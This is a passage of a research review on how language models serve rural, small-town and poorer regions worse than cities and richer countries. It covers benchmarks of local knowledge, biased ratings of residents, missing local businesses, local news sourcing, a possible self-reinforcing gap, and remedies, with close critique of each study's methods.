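The result for employers is weaker than it looks, because percentage errors can be much larger for overestimates than for underestimates. A model that guessed 1,000 employees for every employer would be off by 90 per cent for one with 10,000 staff and by 900 per cent for one with 100. Employers in small cities tend to be smaller, so this model would seem more accurate for large cities. Salaries vary much less from place to place, which makes the salary gap more convincing.

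The strongest correlation in the study was −0.41, between the logarithm of an area's population and the error in GPT-4's salary estimates, so population accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in that error. Among the other results, at least one row of figures for a Llama 2 model appears under two different tasks, probably because of a copying mistake. The paper also marks a correlation of −0.008 as highly significant, which is impossible with 384 areas.

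GPT-4's salary estimates were the most accurate overall, but their errors also depended most on city size. Godey and colleagues likewise found that average performance can improve while the relative gap widens. Even the smallest places in the job-market test were cities with their own labour markets, so the result can't be applied directly to villages.

### Neighbourhoods inside large cities

Coverage can also differ within one city. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6 Luna and found that the accuracy of their information about venues varied with a neighbourhood's population density, education and income.

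*Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) tested what models assume about a neighbourhood from its description. The study used 2021 phone data from 8,756 small areas in and around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The models received each area's income, age profile, ethnic make-up, transport links and similar details, and had to predict whether its residents scored low, medium or high on measures such as the total distance they travelled.

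Random guesses would be right a third of the time. The best language model for each city and measure averaged 43.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for the best statistical model trained on data from the same city. The language models therefore improved on chance by about two-fifths as much as the statistical models did. Some gap was expected, because the language models had no examples to learn from.

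Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that performed best on most measures, made nearly the same assumptions everywhere. In 25 of 28 combinations of city and measure, it consistently associated a larger Asian population with greater mobility. In the phone data, a larger Asian population was associated with lower mobility in 27 of the 28. Whenever the model showed a clear tendency for Black populations, it associated a larger one with lower mobility.

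The prompts named the metropolitan area but not the neighbourhood, so they tested general assumptions rather than memory of a particular place. Abrar and colleagues also left out areas with fewer than 20 phones and did not compare neighbourhoods by how much people had written about them online. Their results are a reason to be wary of models that fill gaps with stereotypes, but they don't show that models do worse in neighbourhoods with little online coverage. A model that applies the same assumptions to Atlanta and San Francisco might also apply them to a farming county, but that would need a separate test.

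### What models take a city to be

When a user asks about "a city" without naming it, a model has to assume something about its size and services. In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure those assumptions. They gave ten open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) anonymous facts about 2,000 real urban centres and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how typical each centre was of what people mean by a city.

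Most of the models favoured places with more buildings, more mapped infrastructure and faster population growth. In the study, their "default city" has a population of 500,000, compared with 110,000 for the global benchmark.

The 500,000 figure is good evidence that models treated larger cities as more typical, but not that they pictured a city of half a million people. For each model, the researchers took the fifth of cities with the highest ratings and calculated their median population. If a model always rated larger cities as more typical, that group would be the largest fifth of all cities, and its median would be at the 90th percentile of all cities by population, which is where the published figure falls.

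The pattern seems solid. In a second sample of 512 cities, 285 of 291 relationships between a city's features and its rating pointed in the same direction. Ratings of how typical a city was also closely matched ratings of how desirable it was, where the researchers could compare the two reliably, so the models may have been partly judging which cities were better.

This tendency could harm people in small places if a model recommended a bus service or specialist clinic that only a large city would have. But the researchers asked for ratings rather than advice, and all their examples were urban centres. People might also rate a large place as a more typical "city" than a small one. To learn about the effect on rural users, researchers would have to ask models for practical advice without using the word "city" and check which services the answers depended on.

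### Local government questions and French regions

Newer models also score lower on local information in tests, although these tests don't separate small towns from large cities. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 4,097 questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each question had eight options, and a model had to select all the correct ones and no others. Average accuracy was 65.6 per cent for federal government, 62.6 per cent for states and provinces, and 56.7 per cent for local government.

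Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7 per cent on a sample of 150 questions, so most of the questions were answerable. The best model scored 78.3 per cent on the full set. The gap between federal and local scores varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggested that training data contain few local sources. They attributed 72 per cent of all errors to retrieval problems, such as failing to find the right page, so the results reflect searching more than stored knowledge. Local government includes San Francisco as well as small municipalities, and the overall scores would not show any difference between them.

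*CARTE* (2026) found that models knew France's capital region better than its other regions. The topics they knew least about included agriculture and local produce, but also history and planning. The other regions include large cities such as Lyon and Marseille, so the comparison shows an advantage for Paris and its surroundings more than for cities in general.

### Why tests can hide a rural gap

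Many tests of language models leave out small places. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on coordinates and geography using GeoNames places with more than 15,000 people, a threshold that excludes Othello, the farming town in Washington. The researchers acknowledge that GeoNames favours urban areas, but their threshold adds to the bias, because the full database also lists hills, rivers and much smaller settlements.

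Models rarely identified even these towns and cities correctly from their coordinates. When Truong and colleagues tested this, the average score was 7.3 per cent and the best was 23.0 per cent. Models often named a larger place nearby. For example, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a state capital, when given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria. This suggests that well-known cities can displace smaller neighbours in a model's answers. However, the researchers did not publish separate scores for their three population classes of cities.

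Tests written from published text can hide gaps in a model's knowledge of small places, because they leave out facts that nobody has published. Suppose residents could supply 100 useful facts about a town and 100 about a village. Websites contain 80 of the town's facts but only 10 of the village's, and a model has learned half of the published facts about each place. The model would score 50 per cent for both places on a test written from those websites, even though it knows 40 of the town's facts and only five of the village's.

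LocalBench could include a county without a suitable news outlet or forum only through official statistics, and only 681 counties had figures for all 34 measures. The rural counties with news and forum questions are therefore probably better documented than most rural counties, so a separate rural score might overstate how well models know the others.

Differences in question difficulty can also hide a gap between what a model has learned about rural and urban places. A rural county may have only one public library, so a model asked for the number of libraries could guess correctly without having learned anything about the county. Guessing would rarely work for a large urban county with dozens of branches. The model might therefore score higher on this question for the rural county even if it had learned less about it.

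When models score very low overall, the gap between their scores on rural and urban places can only be small. GPT-4.1 got 6.2 per cent of LocalBench's numerical questions right without search. If a third of those questions were about rural counties and the model got them all wrong, it would still have scored only 9.3 per cent on the rest. A small gap on such questions could mean either that models know rural places nearly as well as cities or that they can answer very few of the questions from memory.

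A fairer test would draw places at random from a complete census list, including settlements with fewer than 2,500 people and farms outside any town. Researchers would ask models the same practical questions about each place, such as where the nearest emergency department is and who maintains the road. Local residents would supply some of the facts, so the test would not be limited to published information, and other residents would answer the questions to show how hard the questions were. Reporting the results by settlement size and by the amount of online text would help separate the effect of being small from the effect of being poorly documented.

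## Do language models serve poorer regions worse?

Language models make larger errors on national statistics for poorer countries than for richer ones, and they give less specific travel advice for places in poorer countries. When a prompt requires them to rate people by where they live, they also tend to rate residents of poorer places lower. These are separate outcomes, so a model could give Niger's birth rate correctly and describe its people warmly, yet have nothing to suggest to a visitor. Most of the evidence compares whole countries, so it is of little use for measuring the gap between cities and villages within them.

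### Errors in national statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. They measured error as

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. If the figure is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both have an error of 0.5.

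The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

The choice of statistics may explain part of this gap. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can be nearly right by answering 100 per cent for every rich country. Relative errors also grow when the true figure is small. If a model's answer for carbon dioxide emissions per person is 0.2 tonnes too high, the error is 0.02 for a country that emits 8 tonnes and 0.67 for one that emits 0.1. Emissions were among the three statistics that contributed most to the gaps. But so was the share of energy from renewable sources, which tends to be higher in poor countries, so small true figures can't explain the whole gap.

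Official statistics for poor countries can also be wrong. Suppose the true value of a statistic is 100 in two countries, but the poorer one reports 130 because its last survey was unreliable. A model that answers 100 for both has an error of 0 for the richer country and 0.23 for the poorer one, although it was right both times. A model that found the official 130 online would have an error of 0 for the poorer country. Web search cut the income gap for one model from 0.15 to 0.02, which suggests the official figures were easy to find but not that they were accurate.

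### What newer models score

The gap in national statistics persists in much newer models. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 population and health questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) answered 66 to 79 per cent of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28 or 29 per cent of the Nigerian ones.

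All but 11 of the Nigerian questions name a particular survey or census, which avoids conflicting official figures. However, 81 of them come from a single report on a 2024 health survey, so the test measures knowledge of that report more than of Nigeria. Some of the British and American answers, such as those on water and sanitation, are probably close to 100 per cent and easy to guess. Afolabi and colleagues argued that the Nigerian report's recency was not the problem, because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions concerned that census.

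They also tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98 per cent of questions about politics and 96 per cent about culture, but only 26 per cent about statistics. They attribute this to the statistics being in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. British and American statistics appear in tables too, so the format alone can't account for the gap between countries. Journalists and researchers may repeat the British and American figures in prose far more often. Models also struggle with statistics about rich countries, as the low scores on American county statistics in LocalBench showed.

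Other recent tests found gaps in different kinds of knowledge:

- *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of social norms with the actual norms. GPT-5.4's estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones in Western societies and 0.76 in African ones. Its average error was almost the same for both until the researchers removed its overall tendency to guess too high or too low.
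- In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), national income per person accounted for 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in models' errors between countries.
- *TiEBe* (2025) reports that models recalled notable events better for countries with higher income and more schooling.
- *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models checked claims from richer regions such as North America more accurately than claims from the Global South.

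In *ListQA* (2026), models did worst on African and Asian subjects but as well on South American subjects as on North American and European ones, so a region's wealth is not the only factor. That fits the earlier finding that Latin America produces more than its share of web text.

Models may serve poorer regions worse even when they are given the relevant facts. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on distances, directions and other spatial questions. Without outside information, the models scored 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points higher on high-income countries. When the researchers supplied relevant facts and a calculation tool, the gap grew to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. But the material for high-income countries contained about twice as many facts on average, which may explain the wider gap.

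Böckling and colleagues sorted their questions by both population density and income, which could help separate the gap between villages and cities from the gap between poor and rich countries. But only 502 of their 46,060 questions concern thinly populated areas in low-income countries, compared with 5,521 for such areas in high-income countries.

### Less specific travel advice

In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) asked GPT-4 and four open models for travel advice and short stories about settlements with more than 1,000 inhabitants. They averaged the results over three random samples, each with about 4,000 settlements in 190 countries. The samples included small towns and villages, but the published results are by country.

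Each answer's uniqueness score rises when it contains words that rarely appear in answers about other places, such as "dosa" for India. Travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa was 37 to 43 per cent less unique than advice for North America, depending on the model. Stories set in North America also named about twice as many places.

The uniqueness score may exaggerate the difference. Sub-Saharan Africa has far more countries than North America, and a dish or landscape that many neighbouring countries share will score lower than one found in a single country. Bhagat and colleagues also did not measure whether the places in the answers were real or relevant, so an invented museum would count as detail. When the country was poor, GPT-4 was more likely to reply that it didn't know a place or that the place wasn't known for tourism, which is less useful than a good itinerary but better than a made-up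 one.

The stories differed in mood as well as detail. GPT-4 labelled about 47 per cent of those set in sub-Saharan Africa as depicting hardship, compared with 20 per cent of those set in North America, although it also found some joy in 99 per cent of all the stories. Many families in Niger do face hardship, and depicting it is neither a factual error nor a lack of detail. It becomes a stereotype if models write about little else, which could be checked by comparing their stories with those by local writers.

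### Rating the people who live there

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 places around the world and asked them to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on various topics. Some topics, such as population density and infant mortality, had known answers. Others were the average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of the residents. The researchers argued that on these topics a fair model should give every place the same rating, answer at random or refuse.

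The models did well on the factual topics. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for infant mortality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the real rates. On the subjective topics, models tended to rate people higher where more infants survive, which the researchers used as a measure of living conditions. They combined three quantities into a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of requests the model answered. If ρ is 0.6 and MAD is 0.8, a model that always answers scores 0.48, and one that refuses half the time scores 0.12. The table shows the results for intelligence.

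| Model | Correlation with infant survival | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Gemini Pro and Mixtral had almost the same correlation, but Mixtral's bias score was about a third as high. Mixtral must have given less varied ratings or refused more often. The score therefore measures how much prejudice a user would see, which can be much less than the model has learned.

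The rating format doesn't seem to have created the pattern. When Manvi and colleagues asked about things that hardly vary from place to place, such as residents' body temperature, the models' ratings showed little agreement. Infant survival predicted the subjective ratings better than population density did, so across the world the low ratings followed poverty more closely than remoteness. Large differences between countries could still hide a rural disadvantage within individual countries.

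### Twenty million forced choices

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) reports a much larger audit. Between March and May 2025, the researchers sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Each query compared two places on one of 311 qualities, for example "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The researchers asked about each pair twice, once in each order. If the model chose the same place both times, that place gained a point and the other lost one.

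When the model was asked where people are smarter, its answers put every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the lowest. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it tended to choose whiter or richer neighbourhoods as having more beautiful residents. But poorer countries did well on some cultural questions. Iran ranked first for poetry, and Nigeria ranked high for music.

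Kerche and colleagues instructed the model, "You have to pick one." When they asked ChatGPT which country was best without this instruction, it gave a long answer with several criteria. Even with the instruction, about 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on insulting questions such as where people are uglier.

The rankings also don't show how strong each preference was. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1. With two possible answers, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/0.1, or 10. If the model favoured Germany by only 55 to 45, the odds would become (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and it would choose Germany 88 per cent of the time. A weak association could therefore produce a ranking that looks like a strong preference.

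Kerche and colleagues suggest five kinds of bias to explain their maps:

- Availability bias arises when little accessible text about a place exists.
- Pattern bias comes from repeating common word combinations.
- Averaging bias comes from blending many sources into one view.
- Trope bias is the repetition of stereotypes.
- Proxy bias occurs when something measurable, such as Michelin stars, stands in for a quality that is hard to measure.

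They describe these categories as their own interpretation and did not correlate the rankings with income or the amount of text about each place. France's first place for bread could fit several of the five categories. The University of Oxford announced the audit under the title *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), but it can't show amplification because it did not compare the rankings with those that the training text alone would produce.

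The audit covered no rural areas. Its smallest American cities had 250,000 people and its smallest British ones 100,000. It cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that did include rural areas, although that study measured detail rather than judgement. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT about environmental justice in every US county and were less likely to get detailed answers for rural and lower-income ones.

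Models can also favour people from poorer countries. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models chose between requests from people in different countries, and tended to select those from poorer countries of the Global South. This preference was weak or absent when both countries had the same income. A country's poverty can evidently lead models to favour its people when deciding who should get help, but to rate them lower when judging who is more intelligent.

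### Street scenes

In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 street-view images from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models described each scene once without a stated viewpoint and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. The descriptions without a viewpoint were closest to the European and North American ones, at an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other regions. All the instructions were in English, which may have contributed to this difference.

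Zhao and colleagues also used a program to score how positive the descriptions were. Nine of the ten regions with the lowest scores were in the Global South, but so were five of the ten with the highest, including Middle Africa and the Pacific islands. The content of the images explained some of the differences. When the researchers adjusted for the type of scene, Western Africa's score rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

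A less positive description isn't necessarily unfair. For photographs of Britain and Ireland, the models' descriptions scored between 0.82 and 0.98, while people's scored only 0.39. A lower score elsewhere might therefore be closer to what residents would write, but the study had no human descriptions from other regions to check this. It used only images from urban centres and towns, so it didn't test how models describe villages.

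### Telling a model where the user is

Many chatbots receive the user's location along with the question. This can prevent the mistake that *Location Not Found* measured, where a model assumes the wrong country. It can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 location-neutral requests and told them that the user was in one of 193 countries. A model told that the user was in Kiribati answered a request for a metaphor about time with "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

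When no location was stated, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the country being tested in 0.04 per cent of its answers. The rate rose to 31.7 per cent when the location appeared in both the user's message and the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). Where a developer puts the location can also make a considerable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0 per cent of answers when the location was in the user's message, but in 3.8 per cent when it was in the system prompt.

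Unwanted mentions of places had no significant association with national income or internet use. They were most frequent for Oceania and generally below average for Asia. Col and Chan counted these mentions but did not judge the quality of the answers. A Kenyan student who asks for a story and gets one set in Nairobi, for example, may be pleased or may have wanted a different kind of story.

### Training data, later training or the prompt?

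The gap in factual knowledge probably begins with the training corpus. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 models, including some without this later training, and all 20 had a gap of at least 0.1 between the regions with the largest and smallest errors. Later training therefore can't be the only cause.

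Bhagat and colleagues counted how often each country's name appeared in The Pile, a rough substitute for GPT-4's training corpus. The table shows correlations for GPT-4 across countries.

| Measure | With income per person | With mentions in The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness of travel advice | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Places named in stories | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Stories that depict hardship | −0.54 | −0.20 |

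Unique travel advice was linked slightly more closely to the amount of text about a country than to its income, which fits the idea that models have less to draw on for some countries. Hardship in the stories was linked much more closely to income. Adding more text about poor countries might do little to change the mood of the stories if that text is also mostly about poverty. But rich countries also tend to be mentioned more, and the study did not separate the effects of income and amount of text.

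A model's judgements are the hardest outputs to trace to a source. GPT-4 Turbo's written ratings of residents' morality had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. When Manvi and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit, the correlation was 0.55, although the differences between places could be tiny. Later training may have taught the model to write nearly the same number for every place without removing the underlying association. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback caused the refusals in their audit, but they had no access to an earlier version of the model. Researchers could test both explanations on an open model by asking the same questions before and after each stage of training.

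Col and Chan changed only the prompt, so the effect of a stated location depends on it. Even the word "Unknown" in place of a country raised Llama's rate of unwanted mentions, such as "in the kingdom of Unknown", from 0.04 to as much as 2.9 per cent. They tried further training on two small models, but it made almost no difference to Llama and increased unwanted mentions in Qwen3-8B.

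## Who is harmed, and does the gap reinforce itself?

Wrong local answers from AI assistants can waste people's time and send customers elsewhere, but there is little evidence on whether they harm rural people more than city people. The most careful studies cover cities, and the main comparison that includes rural areas comes from a company that sells a remedy. The gap could also reinforce itself if weaker answers led to less use and less local writing. Researchers have observed only parts of this process.

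### Doctors who aren't there

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, then looked up each name in official registers. Only 10.8 per cent of the doctors GPT-5.6 Terra recommended without web search matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 63.9 per cent with search. For nursing homes, search raised the share from 32.7 to 71.2 per cent.

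The wrong names often looked convincing. When GPT-5.6 Terra named doctors without search, 46 per cent of those with no match in the city shared a name with a real clinician elsewhere. A patient would have to phone or travel to discover the mistake.

Without search, recommendations of real doctors were concentrated in the largest metropolitan areas, but with search they were about equally common in large and small ones. The smallest area had about 600,000 people, so this result may not hold for a town of 5,000. A doctor also counted as a match only if the register listed a practice in the area's main city. Many small towns have no doctor, so a rural version of the test would need a rule for how far away a matching doctor can be.

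Birdeye, which sells software for managing business listings, compared urban and rural areas. It ran about 2,400 searches for dentists, health care, restaurants and self-storage, and Near Media reported that the searches covered urban, suburban and rural parts of Illinois. Birdeye found that the assistants made worse errors in suburban and rural areas, which it attributed to fewer reviews and fewer updated listings. Google and Bing did best overall. One of the largest errors was DeepSeek's answer to a search for urgent care in Decatur, Illinois, which the model may have confused with the Decatur in Georgia or Alabama.

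Birdeye has an interest in finding such errors because its customers pay it to correct them, and its test covered only one state. Its point about the consequences of a mistake is still a good one. A wrong address might delay a city resident by five minutes and a rural resident by an hour. The rural resident would then lose 12 times as much time even if the assistant made the same number of errors in both places.

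### Businesses that assistants don't name

Jacob Thebault-Spieker, who worked on several of the mapping studies, has argued that missing map data costs rural businesses money. According to Insight on Business' *Rural communities could be left behind by AI*, he told a rural economic summit in Wisconsin that drivers whose navigation app doesn't show a rural café will stay on the interstate and eat at an urban chain. He expected AI to make this effect much larger. That would happen only if assistants left out rural businesses more often than urban ones and customers followed the assistants' suggestions.

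Some evidence suggests that customers respond to AI assistants' recommendations. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) cites research in which an assistant's recommendation raised searches for a brand by 4.3 percentage points among people who had shown no previous interest in it.

Pitenin's own study shows which businesses the assistants leave out. Pitenin listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali, then put 96 questions to four assistants over seven days. The assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues, though any short list leaves out most of a crowded market. They named between five and six venues per answer, so if each had always given the same answer to the same question, the four together could have named at most about 2,200.

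The choice of venues is more informative. A venue with its own website had 1.9 times the odds of appearing, and venues with more reviews and more mentions elsewhere on the web also did better. A higher star rating made no significant difference to whether a venue appeared at all. If the same holds elsewhere, a good rural café with few reviews would be at a disadvantage. But Canggu and Ubud are dense tourist areas, where a venue competes with hundreds of others, while a village café may be the only one for miles. Norly, which funded and ran the study, has a commercial interest in how visible businesses are to AI.

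Reports on small businesses in general are weaker evidence of a rural disadvantage. MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT regularly ignores small Canadian businesses in searches* (2026) described an October study in which AI searches for shops, restaurants and specialist services mentioned independent businesses less than half the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of the suitable businesses were independent. If independents made up 40 per cent of the suitable businesses and 45 per cent of the recommendations, they would be overrepresented. Independent businesses are also common in Toronto and Montreal, so the figure alone doesn't show how rural businesses fare.

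Dasilva (2026), in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*, reports an analysis of 460,000 shopping responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI products. Vaer AI carried out the research in partnership with Lightspeed, which Dasilva runs and which sells software to shops and restaurants. Large chains and small retailers each supplied about 38 per cent of the sources the assistants cited, but the chains got 52 per cent of the top recommendations and the small retailers 20 per cent. The assistants had found the small retailers' pages, so thin coverage can't explain the difference. Adding the word "independent" to the request more than doubled small retailers' share.

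AI assistants can misdescribe city businesses too. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that three assistants had described 93 per cent of 165 London businesses inaccurately. The test included more than 13,000 questions, or about 79 per business, so if one wrong answer was enough to put a business in the 93 per cent, an error rate of only about 3 per cent per answer would produce that result. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* reported that reliance on AI recommendations moved restaurant spending towards independent restaurants in a simulation for five US cities.

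### Local news as a source

Searchable, the company behind the London test, sells services that help businesses appear in AI answers. It also tested how assistants use local news. Waugh (2026) reported the results for the trade magazine Press Gazette in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*. Searchable asked five AI services 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, using 30,000 prompts in total. The questions covered topics such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions.

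ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3 per cent of questions and local news for 0.9 per cent. Waugh also reports that local newspapers made up 21.2 per cent of ChatGPT's citations, slightly more than the 18.8 per cent for national newspapers. The two local news figures must be percentages of different things. The 0.9 per cent may cover only questions about councils, and the 21.2 per cent may be a share of news citations alone. Quoting the 0.9 per cent by itself would be misleading.

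A preference for official pages doesn't always harm the reader. A council's website is the best source for the date of a road closure, but the preference is a problem when the reader asks whether the council handled the closure well. The newspaper loses a visit in both cases. These percentages combine all 100 places, so they don't show whether residents of small towns get worse answers than residents of Manchester, or whether small-town newspapers lose more.

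### Health tools and rural proofing

Some AI tools affect people who never use a chatbot, because a hospital or public agency uses them to set priorities. Rural proofing means checking how a policy or tool would work in rural areas early enough to change it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memo on Kansas published in June, proposes it for health and social services. The memo asks the state to do five things:

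- Include rural conditions in the work of any state AI task force.
- Require rural proofing before agencies adopt or expand high-impact AI tools.
- Consult rural residents regularly through local partners they trust.
- Publish the approach so that other states can copy it.
- Teach residents, students, frontline workers and agencies about AI.

Suppose a clinic uses a tool that predicts who will miss an appointment and sends those patients a reminder. The reminder may work in a city where patients forget, but it won't help a rural patient who has no transport, even if the prediction is correct. A clinic that first checked patients' distance and access to transport might pay for a lift instead.

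The memo cites health research for its claim that AI can deepen disparities when developers overlook rural conditions. It also argues that rural health systems have fewer providers and backup resources when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to expect each error to do more harm, but it doesn't show that AI tools make more errors in rural Kansas.

Small samples make this hard to check. If reviewers examined 50 rural cases and found 10 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. A tool with a 12 per cent error rate in cities might be as accurate in the countryside or far worse. Several counties would have to pool their cases to tell which.

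### Stereotyped descriptions

The evidence that models rate people lower or write gloomier stories about them comes almost entirely from comparisons between countries or between urban neighbourhoods. It gives some reason to expect rural stereotypes but doesn't measure them. Siegel Family Endowment's *Rural Innovation Is Happening. Why Don’t We Hear More About It?* summarises a consultation on storytelling about rural America. Participants saw risks of misrepresentation and oversimplification when outsiders frame the story. They were discussing stories told by people, but models are trained on such stories.

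### Extra work for users in Kenya and Nigeria

Oyemike and colleagues use the term "alignment debt" for the extra work people do when an AI system fits their circumstances badly. About half of their Kenyan and Nigerian respondents had cultural and linguistic problems, and 43.1 per cent had trouble with slow answers or weak internet signals. 33.8 per cent complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 14.0 per cent struggled to write prompts that worked.

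Most respondents (84.6 per cent) checked answers against another source. The share was 91.5 per cent among those who had complained about reliability and 80.8 per cent among the rest. People with connection problems checked slightly less often than others, which could be chance but is plausible because checking an answer online uses more data.

Checking answers is sensible anywhere, and the survey had no comparison group in a richer country, so it can't show how much of the work is specific to Kenya and Nigeria. It also didn't separate rural from urban respondents. Oyemike and colleagues recruited people mainly through social media and professional networks, and 95 per cent were under 35. The researchers argue that the burden is probably heavier for people with less schooling or poorer connections, which would include many villagers.

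### How the gap could feed itself

The feedback argument has five steps:

1. Models know less about rural places, so their answers there are worse.
2. Rural people therefore use assistants less.
3. Developers get fewer ratings and corrections from them.
4. Local websites lose readers to assistants, earn less and publish less.
5. Model-written text fills the space, and later models train on it.

Some evidence supports the first step, mostly from small cities and Birdeye's test. Reported use of generative AI is also lower in rural America. Mary Snapp, an adviser at Microsoft, put it at about 16 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent in urban America, according to Western Iowa Today. It isn't clear whether these are shares of people or of households, and Microsoft has an interest in wider adoption.

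Even if the figures are right, they don't show that poor answers discourage rural people from using assistants. Rural Americans are older on average, which could also explain lower use, and people who have never tried an assistant can't have quit because of its answers. A better test would follow new users in rural and urban areas and ask those who stopped why they did.

Lower rural use would reduce rural feedback. If a fifth of Americans are rural, then by Snapp's figures they make up only about 11 per cent of users, and they would supply the same share of ratings if everyone rated answers equally often. It is uncertain how much this matters. Ratings can teach a model to be clearer or more cautious, but they don't supply local facts such as a clinic's new opening hours.

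The evidence on local writing is mostly about large publishers. TechCentral.ie (2026), in *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year*, blamed AI search for a fall in visits to England's 20 largest news sites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*, reported a similar complaint from Sarah Lester, the newspaper's editor. Lester also blamed the BBC's expansion into local news, and her newspaper serves a large city. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories and found extensive knowledge of current events even without web search. Readers could use these models to get some news without visiting the site that reported it, but the study doesn't show how many do. Small newspapers were also closing long before chatbots appeared.

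The second and fourth steps partly conflict. If rural people seldom use assistants, the assistants can't take many readers away from the local newspaper. If rural use caught up with urban use, the newspaper would lose more readers, but feedback would also increase.

The best precedent for the last step is the bot-written Wikipedia articles about small towns. A language model could do more harm than those bots because it can invent details. If several travel sites published the same invented founding date for a village, a later model might learn it as a well-supported fact.

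A gap that reinforces itself need not grow forever. Suppose the original gap is g, and each full cycle adds a fraction k of the gap added in the cycle before. The total is then

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If the process had four links and each passed on half of the effect, k would be 1/16, and the gap would end up only about 7 per cent larger. If k were 0.5, it would double. At 1 or above, it would keep growing. These values are invented, and the observations so far are too patchy to estimate the real one.

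### When weaker answers still help, and when better ones hurt

For someone in a town without a lawyer, the alternative to an assistant's advice may be no advice at all. Many questions, such as what a clause in a lease means, need little local knowledge. Assistants could therefore help rural people more than city people, even while they have less information about rural places. KCUR's *How do you attract people and businesses to rural Kansas?* (2023) described towns in western Kansas that were trying an AI tool to attract growth. The owner of a struggling coffee shop in Liberal hoped that such tools would help. The same shortage of professionals also makes errors more dangerous, because there may be nobody nearby to correct bad medical advice.

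More coverage isn't always welcome. Residents of a village with a narrow road and a popular swimming spot may not want assistants to recommend it. Collecting more text from small places also increases the risk to privacy. "The vet who lost her licence" could describe many people in a city, but everyone in a village of 200 would know who she was.

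## What narrows the gap?

Giving a model a verified list of local places is the best-supported remedy for invented answers. In a large test on restaurants, it almost eliminated them. But the models still left out many of the listed restaurants, and a list can't help places missing from it, as many rural places are. More rural content would make such lists fuller, but the fastest ways of creating it add the least local detail. Rebalancing training data is less certain to work. It greatly helped one program that located rural Twitter users but barely helped another.

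### Importing official maps

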